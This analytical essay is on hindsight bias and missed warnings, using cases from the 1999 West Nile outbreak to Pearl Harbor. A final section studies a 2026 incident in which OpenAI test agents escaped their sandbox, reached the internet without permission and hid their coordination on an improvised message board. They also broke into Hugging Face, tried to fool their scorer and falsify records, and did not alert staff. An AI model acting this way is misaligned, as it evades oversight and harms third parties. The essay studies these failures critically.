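On 23 August, a doctor at a Queens hospital told the city's health department about two patients with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Investigators soon found more patients, several with severe muscle weakness, which is unusual in encephalitis. On 3 September, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that the patients' samples had tested positive for St. Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease that American doctors already knew. The city began spraying against mosquitoes the same day.

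The test detected antibodies, which the body makes against a virus. West Nile virus is closely related to the St. Louis virus, and antibodies against one can react in a test for the other. The laboratory was testing for viruses known in North America, and nobody had found West Nile in the Western Hemisphere before.

Either virus would therefore be likely to produce a positive result. Suppose the test is positive in 90 percent of patients with St. Louis encephalitis and 80 percent of patients with West Nile. A positive result then multiplies the odds of St. Louis against West Nile by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. The result seemed conclusive because it ruled out the other viruses on the list, which didn't include West Nile.

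Birds had been dying too. People had found dead crows in the city over the summer, and in early September several birds, including flamingos, died at the Bronx Zoo. Tracey McNamara, the zoo's chief pathologist, doubted that the cause was St. Louis encephalitis, because birds carry that virus but don't usually die of it. She thought the same unknown disease might be killing birds and people.

Her evidence went to different agencies than the hospitals' did. Health departments and the CDC dealt with sick people, while wildlife officials, the zoo and the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Iowa dealt with sick animals. The diagnosis also helped keep the two investigations separate. If the patients had St. Louis encephalitis, the dead birds must have had something else, so the people investigating the human outbreak saw little reason to study the birds, which were the best evidence that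 the diagnosis was wrong.

The laboratory in Iowa grew a virus from the birds and sent it to the CDC, which identified it in late September as West Nile or a closely related virus. At about the same time, researchers in California found a matching virus in brain tissue from people who had died. By the end of the outbreak, 62 people were known to have fallen ill, and seven had died.

The mistake probably did little harm to the first response, since killing mosquitoes makes sense against either virus. It mattered more for understanding what had happened, because a virus new to the hemisphere could spread far beyond New York, as this one did.

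The laboratory needed a test that would come out differently if the diagnosis was wrong, such as growing the virus or reading its genetic sequence. Repeating its antibody test on every patient would not have helped much, and could have made the laboratory more confident in the wrong diagnosis each time. The dead crows could have helped the CDC as much as the cloud of gas outside the window helped Apollo 13's controllers.

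### Stockwell and the opposite error

On 22 July 2005, police officers in London shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, because they believed he was a suicide bomber. Two weeks earlier, bombers had killed 52 people on the city's transport system. The day before the shooting, four more men had tried and failed to do the same. Police were watching the block of flats where de Menezes lived because they had found an address there connected with one of those four men.

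The officers who followed Jean Charles de Menezes were never sure he was the suspect. He got off a bus at Brixton, found the Underground station closed, and got back on. This is normal for a commuter, but it can also look like an attempt to shake off pursuers. As reports passed from the surveillance team to the control room and on to the armed officers, the doubt about who he was was largely lost. Armed officers reached Stockwell station after he had gone in, ran onto the train and killed him.

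Here, people mistook an ordinary journey for an attack. Warnings to take unusual signs seriously would not have protected de Menezes, since the officers were already doing that. Speaking up did not protect him either. The officers talked to one another throughout, but they passed on the suspicion without its uncertainty. Columbia's managers also received a simplified report, but theirs was reassuring.

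When an action can't be undone, people need to test their account of the situation before they take it. Rudolph's doctors could treat the patient for asthma and see whether she improved, but the officers at Stockwell could not correct their mistake once they had shot a man they took for a bomber. Stopping him before he reached the station would have been a less drastic way to find out who he was, but the armed officers had not arrived in time.

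### What the studies have in common

Testing explanations quickly has the best support. Rudolph found that doctors who followed a diagnosis through several steps did better, and Christianson found that effective teams tested their explanations quickly. Rudolph studied individuals and Christianson studied teams, but both simulated a medical emergency with a fault that staff could find and fix within minutes.

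More than one study also points to checking with other people. The effective teams in Christianson's study confirmed cues with one another, and the firefighters in Barton and Sutcliffe's study described voicing concerns and asking for other views. The later survey supports this, but it is weaker evidence than an independent study would be because some of the same researchers designed it around the same ideas. Stockwell illustrates that what people pass on matters as much as whether they talk.

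The evidence that wandering among diagnoses is dangerous comes from Rudolph's study alone, since the computer model was built from her results. The evidence that updating conflicts with ongoing work comes mainly from Christianson's study. Of these comparisons, only Barton and Sutcliffe's examined institutional pressure and self-interest, though Columbia's history makes it plausible that both matter.

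None of these researchers randomly assigned people to behave in different ways, so we don't know how much a group would gain from copying the successful groups. The two simulations also involved familiar kinds of events, since the doctors knew about blocked tubes and hospital staff know that equipment breaks. In New York, by contrast, the laboratory's list didn't include the right answer, and a pathologist who worked with birds gave the first strong reason to doubt the diagnosis.

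## How much of a missed warning was visible at the time?

The dead crows found in New York in the summer of 1999 look like an obvious warning to readers who already know about West Nile virus, but the people who found them didn't have that knowledge. Nearly every account of a missed warning has this problem, because people write it after the event for readers who know the outcome. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome distorts judgment by a moderate amount on average. This is a good reason to be more skeptical of a claim that people should have seen a disaster coming, but seldom enough to reject it.

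### Four endings to one war

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, imagine a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After Obama wins, the voter concludes that his chances in August were at least 80 percent.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff designed experiments for his doctorate to demonstrate the bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 article, describes a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The passage included details that favored each side. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought in mountains that suited their raids. The British officers became cautious only after several defeats.

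One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that said which outcome had occurred, and each group was given a different one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how likely each of the four outcomes had been. The British actually won, so three of the groups had been told a false outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate by readers who learned no outcome | Average estimate by readers who learned this outcome |
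|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students in Fischhoff's study read the same account of an event, but those told that a particular outcome had occurred judged it more likely than other students did. Fischhoff used four events and repeated two of them with new students. The increase appeared in all 24 comparisons and averaged 10.8 percentage points. Learning an outcome roughly doubled its judged odds, and the effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

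The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. On a seven-point scale of importance, those who believed the British had won rated the officers' new caution 5.8 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who had learned no outcome. Students who knew an ending used it as a frame and picked out the details that fitted it.

These answers are not necessarily mistakes, because people can learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they win a fifth, the judge can properly raise the estimate of their chances above 50 percent. So he asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They could hardly do it, and the reported outcomes still gained 9.2 points on average.

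The Gurkha war gave little support to this second result. Readers who were told of a British victory and tried to ignore it put its chance at 29.8 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for readers who were told no outcome. For two of the other three outcomes, the readers trying to ignore the outcome gave it a lower chance than those told nothing. Fischhoff saw no explanation for this except chance. For the other three events, 11 of 12 comparisons supported the result.

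A third experiment is closer to judging somebody else's missed warning. Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how others, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Students who knew an outcome thought the others had considered it 8.7 points more likely, on average. In a further study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving the events they believed had happened higher chances than they really had.

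### How large is the effect?

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, tested 890 people and found an effect size, *d*, of 0.60 (*d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation). Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, *d* was 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to Seda's study that the two may be the same.

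Larger collections of studies give a steadier estimate of hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which they called small. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a *d* of 0.39. With a *d* of 0.39, the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more likely than about 65 percent of people who don't know it do. Without bias, the figure would be 50 percent.

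Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated how many people would make a different decision because of hindsight bias. Their estimates ranged from zero to an upper end of between 7 and 27 percent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people had learned about the outcome. Both teams found the largest effect for "almanac" questions, which test general knowledge. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like what an accident inquiry examines.

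These averages may still be too low for a real disaster. An investigator may spend months with the outcome and meet the families of the dead, whereas a student reads a paragraph about an obscure war. But the averages give a rough idea of how much to discount judgments made in hindsight. Suppose someone looking back thinks a disaster had a 40 percent chance of happening, given what people knew beforehand. If knowing the outcome doubled the odds they assigned, their unbiased estimate would be 25 percent, which is much lower but still too high to ignore.

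Trying to avoid hindsight bias probably won't remove it. Guilbault and colleagues did not find smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce it. The bias may come partly from ordinary learning, since people update what they know and then can't recall what they thought before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes 2023 experiments in which the bias appeared alongside better estimates of things people had not yet judged. An inquiry might do better to show the early evidence to people who don't know how the case ended, though this is hardly possible with a famous disaster.

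Hindsight bias also affects how people prepare. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes an extreme case in which nothing in the past seems surprising, so people are constantly surprised by what happens next. People who think earlier disasters were obvious will expect the next one to be obvious too.

### Judging a decision by its result

People can remember exactly how unlikely an accident seemed and still condemn a decision because it ended badly. This is called outcome bias, and it differs from hindsight bias, which concerns how foreseeable an event was. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988, though their first experiment had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated that experiment with 692 people and found that outcomes still affected how they rated decisions.

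Knowing how a case turned out affects experts' judgments in their own field. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient, some temporarily and some permanently. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury, and asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. Each anesthesiologist saw only one version of any case, and none knew the purpose of the study.

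The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when Caplan and colleagues changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

The reviewers were asked whether the care was appropriate, and both versions described the same care. Their different ratings are still partly defensible, because in real life a terrible result is some evidence that a doctor did something wrong that the file leaves out. The shift of about 30 points is much larger than the roughly 11 that Fischhoff found for foreseeability. The two scales are not directly comparable, but outcome bias may well be the greater danger when an inquiry is deciding whom to blame.

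Agreement among experts does not solve the problem. Cooper (1992), in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports on a related study in which pairs of reviewers independently read the same files. They agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary and rather better when it was permanent. They might have agreed more about permanent injuries only because both tended to condemn the care once they knew the patient had never recovered.

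### Why it made sense at the time

In 1947, investigators blamed a series of American military air crashes on pilot error. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones found that pilots often misread certain instruments or reached for the wrong control because of how designers had arranged them, so the solution was to change the cockpit. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, use this case to argue that an investigation should start with "human error" rather than stop there, since stopping there would have left new pilots with the same controls.

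Their alternative is local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given what they knew, wanted and attended to. It builds on Herbert Simon's argument in the 1950s that human rationality is bounded because nobody can consider all the options and information that might matter. Allen Newell, who worked with Simon, added that people use the knowledge they have to pursue their goals. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) developed these ideas into an approach to accidents. On this view, an action can be rational from a person's point of view and still be a mistake.

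Woods and Cook describe three ways reviewers who know the outcome misjudge the people involved. The reviewers assume that people will think of what they know whenever it is relevant, although people often fail to recall at work a fact they know in the classroom. They also assume that people notice whatever information is in front of them. Finally, they assume that the goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important one, when people may have been balancing conflicting goals.

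The second assumption is especially tempting after a disaster, because investigators can collect every relevant reading on one page. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, distinguishes available data from data people can observe while busy with other things. In 1995 an airliner turned the wrong way near Cali, Colombia, and hit a mountain. The manufacturer later listed the displays that would have shown the crew they were turning left. Dekker replies that proving the information was there does not explain why two trained pilots missed it.

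Dekker also criticizes the official inquiry into the Cali crash for attributing it to haste. The investigators combined remarks from more than half an hour of conversation, such as the captain's request to keep the speed up, and presented them as signs of one state of mind, although the pilots had a separate reason for each remark at the time. Dekker is right to criticize the method but perhaps too critical of the conclusion. The first officer said they would "have to scramble to get down" as the crew accepted a different runway, so they were thinking about the need to hurry when they made that decision.

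Investigators are supposed to reconstruct what a person saw, in the order they saw it. They start with what the person knew and wanted at the beginning, add each cue when it reached that person, and note what else was going on. They leave out anything the person learned later or that only a colleague knew. Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* (2017) rests on the premise that anyone who really understands the developing situation will also understand the behavior. The spacing of events matters as well as their order, since ten alarms in a minute are a different experience from ten in a week. The book treats workload, distraction and escalating trouble as meaningless without information about timing.

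This is good practice, but it can't fully remove hindsight. The investigator still knows the ending while choosing what to include. An account in which every action made sense may be as artificially neat as one in which every action was a blunder. In studying Mann Gulch, Weick also had to imagine some of what the dead men had thought.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff took part of his inspiration from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, he writes that her *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) showed how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Admiral Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise. A signal here is a cue that the danger produced, and noise is everything that looks similar but has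 another cause. In a passage Fischhoff quotes, Wohlstetter says that a signal has several conflicting meanings before the event but is always clear afterward, because the disaster has shown what it meant.

On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, an Army radar crew on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching and reported it. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due from California, and told the crew not to worry. On most mornings, an explanation like his would have been right. Ten days earlier, the Navy Department had sent Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, a war warning that named the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia as likely targets. Japan did attack the Philippines within hours, so the warning was right about that target, but it directed attention away from Hawaii.

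An investigator who searches the files afterward can also create a pattern by accident. Suppose an intelligence office receives 1,000 reports and, for each of ten possible targets, every report has a 2 percent chance of seeming to point there by coincidence. About 20 reports will seem to point to each target. After an attack on one of them, the investigator finds the 20 reports that pointed to it and may never look at the 180 that pointed elsewhere. To find out whether there was a warning, the investigator has to compare the number of reports for all ten targets. Even 25 reports pointing to the attacked target might not have been a warning, because chance alone often produces an excess of five.

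Noise is a good reason why people didn't know what was coming, but it does not excuse them from preparing for what they couldn't predict. Wohlstetter herself concluded that "no magic will provide certainty" and that plans have to work without it. A commander who can't tell which of ten harbors is in danger may still have the resources to patrol all of them. Unclear signals don't justify keeping the patrols at home unless his resources are so limited that he can patrol only where the signals are clear.

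### Can local rationality excuse anything?

The principle of local rationality, that people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge and goals, seems to excuse everybody. Dekker, in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, calls human error a judgment made in hindsight about actions that made sense to the workers. But a manager who ignores a warning to protect his bonus is also using what he knows to pursue a goal. If the principle applies equally to him and to a careful pilot with a badly designed cockpit, an inquiry can't use it to decide which of them deserves criticism.

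One reply is that explaining an action doesn't mean approving of it. An investigator who learns that the manager was protecting his bonus has found that the bonus scheme needs fixing, which they would have missed by stopping at "negligence." This is a fair defense of the principle as a research method, but it doesn't help an inquiry that also has to decide whether somebody should have done better.

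Woods and Cook call a mistaken assessment a fixation only if people kept it despite "opportunities to revise," meaning cues that could have made them reconsider. Dekker is suspicious of such opportunities because investigators find them by tracing events backward from a crash, and the people involved may never have noticed a choice. His suspicion is reasonable when only the investigator ever saw the opportunity, but much less so when a colleague pointed it out at the time, without knowing how events would end.

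Criticism can also be fair when a check would have taken little effort. A person who declines to spend ten minutes ruling out a disaster has made a poor choice, even if the disaster was unlikely and never happens. This criticism depends on the stakes and the effort required, as the person could see them beforehand, so it applies equally to people who were lucky.

Neither standard is perfect. In almost any large organization, somebody is worried about almost anything, and after a disaster people remember the person who was right. NASA's engineers presumably worried about many hazards that never hurt anyone. Investigators therefore have to ask how many similar objections people raised at the time, and whether this one came with better reasons. Silence is also hard to interpret, because people may see a danger but keep quiet for fear of ridicule. And a check that is easy to do once may be impractical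 to repeat for a thousand equally worrying cues.

### Four questions about a missed cue

An inquiry can turn these points into four questions. They are most useful if investigators answer them separately for each person who could have acted, using only records from before the outcome. The table applies the questions to the managers who refused the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing.

| Question | What the answer helps to decide | Columbia's managers |
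|---|---|---|
| Who had the cue? | Whether the problem lay with a person or with how information traveled | They knew about the strike and heard that the analysis was uncertain |
| How often had similar cues proved harmless? | How much noise surrounded it | NASA knew of four earlier losses of this foam, none of them disastrous, but this piece was unusually large and had hit the wing |
| What would checking have cost? | Whether doubt alone was enough reason to check | Some interrupted experiments and a request to the military |
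| Did anyone read it correctly then? | Whether people could see the danger without knowing the ending | Engineers saw that they needed a picture, but most feared for the tiles and not for the panel that broke |

The answers can conflict, and they do not add up to a score. At Columbia, foam had been harmless on earlier flights, which helps explain why the managers were calm. But checking would have been easy and engineers had asked for it, which makes the managers' inaction harder to defend. This holds even after allowing for hindsight, because a picture was worth taking even if serious damage was unlikely.

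Even the worried engineers were wrong about that panel, so the managers can fairly be criticized for refusing to look, but not for failing to know about the hole.

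## How did OpenAI read the signs before the Hugging Face intrusion?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. Some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May and again in June.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, so what an agent does there should not affect anything outside it. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward for a task in a way its designers didn't intend, for example by finding the answer instead of working it out.

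The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to find the limits of what the models could do. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that made no progress on a task often started looking for another way to get the answer.

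Most of what we know about OpenAI's staff comes from the technical report the company published on 26 August 2026. By then, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence, so it had reason to be careful about what it admitted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. We know what the staff found and did, but mostly have to guess why. Columbia's investigators, by contrast, published e-mails and transcripts.

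| Date | What staff found | How they treated it | What they apparently didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said | Agents had been leaving one another notes for two weeks |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, traced to agents that were using a message board | No need to stop the test | Agents had taken control of a software service the day before |
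| 5 July | Signs of that takeover | A compromise of one service | The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | OpenAI's agents had done it |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity, traced to ExploitGym | Unexpected behavior in a test | It was connected with the break-in |

### Late May: a team notices the message board

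The agents got their software packages from a service called Artifactory, which ran inside OpenAI's research systems. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not find a file left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

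Agents were also trying to reach the internet from sandboxes that should have blocked access, and by 26 May some had found a way. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, what the team concluded or whom it told.

The team had seen that the agents were not properly isolated from the internet or from one another. The attack in July depended on both failures.

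Later accounts disagree about what OpenAI knew and when. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff had not noticed for weeks. After OpenAI published its technical report, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reported that the company had known about the internet access since late May. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had written that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," which WIRED connects to the events of 6 July. All three statements can be true if they refer to different people, since one team knew something in May that Stuckey, by his own account, still did not know in July.

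Other OpenAI agents were posting on a German programming wiki during the same weeks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) counts about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. In the programmer Simon Willison's timeline, the activity stopped on 22 June, "presumably because OpenAI shut them down." If he is right, somebody at OpenAI had already dealt with agents that were messaging one another, five days before the on-call staff had to decide what to do about another group. But Willison is guessing, and the tasks may simply have ended.

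### 27 June: no need to stop the test

On 27 June, a security tool detected a port sweep, a scan for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

OpenAI has not published its reasons, but some are easy to imagine. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so a scan could mean that the test was working. Reward hacking was also familiar. OpenAI calls fighting it a constant effort, and says that most such cheating consists of finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. A message board where agents swapped answers would look like a new way to do the same thing.

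That reading was correct but incomplete, because the activity also fitted an intrusion. People who think a model is cheating on a test worry mainly about whether the score is valid, and can deal with that after the run, whereas people who think an intruder is inside the network need to find out immediately what the intruder has reached. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July.

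### 5 July: a compromise of one service

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it stop working. The next day responders found an unauthorized user and other changes that amounted to a takeover. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service without the weakness. They also notified the company that makes the software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

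For a compromised server, this was a quick and fairly thorough response. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. But agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they had a new message board later that day.

Axios also reports that OpenAI cleared the old message board during the repair. This could have happened even if, as OpenAI says, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance, because rebuilding the service would have removed the board along with everything else.

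The repair resembles the hospital outage that Wears and Webb studied, where staff replaced a broken component and went on believing they understood their systems. Artifactory did have a flaw that needed fixing. But the model that did most of the later hacking had been in training while the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI was about to give it more tasks that it could not solve. If responders had seen the agents' behavior as the problem, and not just the software, they would also have asked what else the agents could reach.

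Stuckey later wrote that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now." His remark suggests that the people in charge had a frame, their investigative thesis, that did not include agents working together.

### 17 to 20 July: writing as a customer

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. According to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech news article, the announcement described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.

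Any large customer would have asked this. But OpenAI was one of the few organizations with agents capable of such an attack, and it had just repaired a service that its agents had taken over. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone asked on 17 July whether its agents were responsible. The connection was less obvious then than it looks now, because the people who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the repair, and other companies and criminals also had capable agents.

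By then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July they gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, but they still saw no link with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders discovered the intrusion on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence, like the agencies that dealt separately with sick people and dead birds in New York in 1999.

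In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but readers would not have guessed from the statement that staff had seen the message board in May and June.

Hugging Face recognized within days that it was dealing with something new. Its chief executive later called the attack "very weird and unprecedented," according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face had a much stronger cue than OpenAI because someone was breaking into its servers, and it was not running a test that could have seemed to explain the activity.

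### What an investigator got wrong

OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she was very wrong about when she started.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. The investigators found more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. She had read that agents were "leaving notes," but thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves, or that agents occasionally came across one another's files. Most of the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked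 so that they could fool it, while she had thought they were after the answer keys. She also had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to try to falsify the records of what they had done.

Cotra knew the subject well and knew that the agents had already hacked a company, yet she gave the notes a harmless explanation. It would be unreasonable to expect the on-call staff to have imagined all this in June, when nothing so serious had been discovered. But Cotra had only news reports at first, while the responders had found the message board itself and could have read it.

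Her figures also come from an investigation that covered 7 to 13 July, so the board that responders found on 27 June may have been much smaller. People who know the figure of 70,000 messages will tend to imagine that all of them were already there in June.

In the firefighting studies, a crew sometimes changed its plan because somebody voiced a concern. OpenAI could not rely on the agents to do the same. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that, among the roughly 1,200 agents, investigators found only a handful that considered alerting the company and none that did. Staff had to notice the signs themselves or depend on their monitoring tools.

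### Judging the decision of 27 June

The four questions about a missed cue are most useful for 27 June, because staff looked into the activity that day and made a decision about it.

The responders had the cue, but they did not know that another team had seen something similar a month earlier. They still did not know on 6 July, when a serious compromise had given everyone a reason to share what they knew. The problem was therefore at least partly one of communication between teams.

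It is harder to say how often similar signs had proved harmless, because OpenAI has not published how many such alerts its staff received. A scan during a hacking test may have been routine. But however common reward hacking was, the message board showed that the agents' isolation had already failed, because isolated agents could not have written to one another.

Checking would have taken little effort. Stopping one run would have wasted some computing time and delayed a result, and reading the messages or telling the head of incident response would have disrupted even less. Even when OpenAI later took the whole service offline, its cyber tests were running again within two days.

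Stopping the run might not have achieved much by itself, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs, and they got out even though OpenAI had done far more on 5 July than stop a test. A pause on 27 June would have helped mainly if someone had used it to ask why isolated agents were exchanging messages.

The responders partly understood the cue. According to OpenAI's account, they identified the message board and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to reach further into the network. That account dates from August, so we can't be sure how clearly anyone described this in June. Nobody is known to have predicted an attack on another company.

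The on-call staff therefore don't deserve blame for failing to foresee the attack. But somebody should have told the people in charge about the message board, since that would have taken one message and no foresight. That failure may have been due more to the reporting rules than to the people on duty.

### No category, poor escalation or weak security?

OpenAI's own explanation is that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories," and that recognizing these behaviors may take expertise from several teams. In September, after the posts on the wiki came to light, it added that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (AI behavior that departs from what the developers intended), including cases that do not look like ordinary security incidents.

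The events of 5 July support this explanation best. Responders knew what a compromised server was and dealt with it competently, but their definition of the incident did not include the cooperation among the agents.

But the explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, and it fits the earlier signs less well. The company was training its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so staff must have been able to imagine agents cooperating. If OpenAI's account is accurate, responders in June even had a good name for what they had found, because forbidden internet access from a sandbox is a familiar kind of event. Staff seem to have lacked a rule about what to do when they saw a message board more than they lacked a word for it.

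There is more direct evidence of poor escalation. Some people knew about the board in May and June, but the leaders who needed to know did not. When WIRED asked why, a spokesperson repeated that an earlier response would have been possible with hindsight. This answer is weak because passing on a colleague's discovery doesn't require hindsight.

The two explanations also overlap, since people report what they consider serious, whether they judge that by a rule or by experience. A warning can also reach the top without changing anything. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes e-mails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as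 fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The warning was about monitoring in general, so it doesn't show that anybody foresaw the attack. But it suggests that better escalation might not have been enough, because a tight schedule can make managers less willing to stop and investigate, as it did at NASA.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says OpenAI sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident entirely. WIRED similarly reports that OpenAI had failed to use long-established isolation methods. Khlaaf rejects the idea that the incident was mainly about a new kind of machine behavior, and says talk of autonomous models helps the company avoid responsibility.

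Khlaaf has a strong case about prevention. The message board in May depended on a login that OpenAI had given all the agents. After 20 July, the company at first cut off all outbound network access from this research environment, then removed Artifactory from it. It could presumably have taken at least some of these steps earlier. Her phrase "perfectly prevented" may be too strong, because the agents also exploited flaws that nobody knew about, but good isolation relies on several barriers because some flaws will be unknown.

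Weak security is a better explanation for the agents' ability to get out than for people's failure to act on the signs they saw. For May and June, the best explanation for that failure seems to be poor escalation, and the missing rule is a likely cause. The lack of a suitable category explains more in July, when responders fixed the software and thought they had finished. These judgments could change if OpenAI published its internal messages from 27 June. If the on-call staff closed the matter as ordinary reward hacking, that frame was to blame. If they reported the message board and a manager decided not to delay the tests, the pressure to release models mattered much more than it now appears.

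### What OpenAI has reviewed since

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, separately from its technical report. It also described a new escalation protocol, which will have unauthorized coordination between agents or runs as one of its triggers. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who can decide to pause a run. Under such a rule, the on-call staff would have had to report the message board on 27 June even if they thought it harmless.

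The company has since replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging about July, but the monitoring tool had already worked on 27 June. The difficulty came afterward, when people had to decide what the alert meant.

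The protocol also depends on employees being willing to speak up. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, whose job had included talking to METR about the investigation. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that Korbak said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Even if that is true, colleagues who doubt it may keep their worries to themselves.

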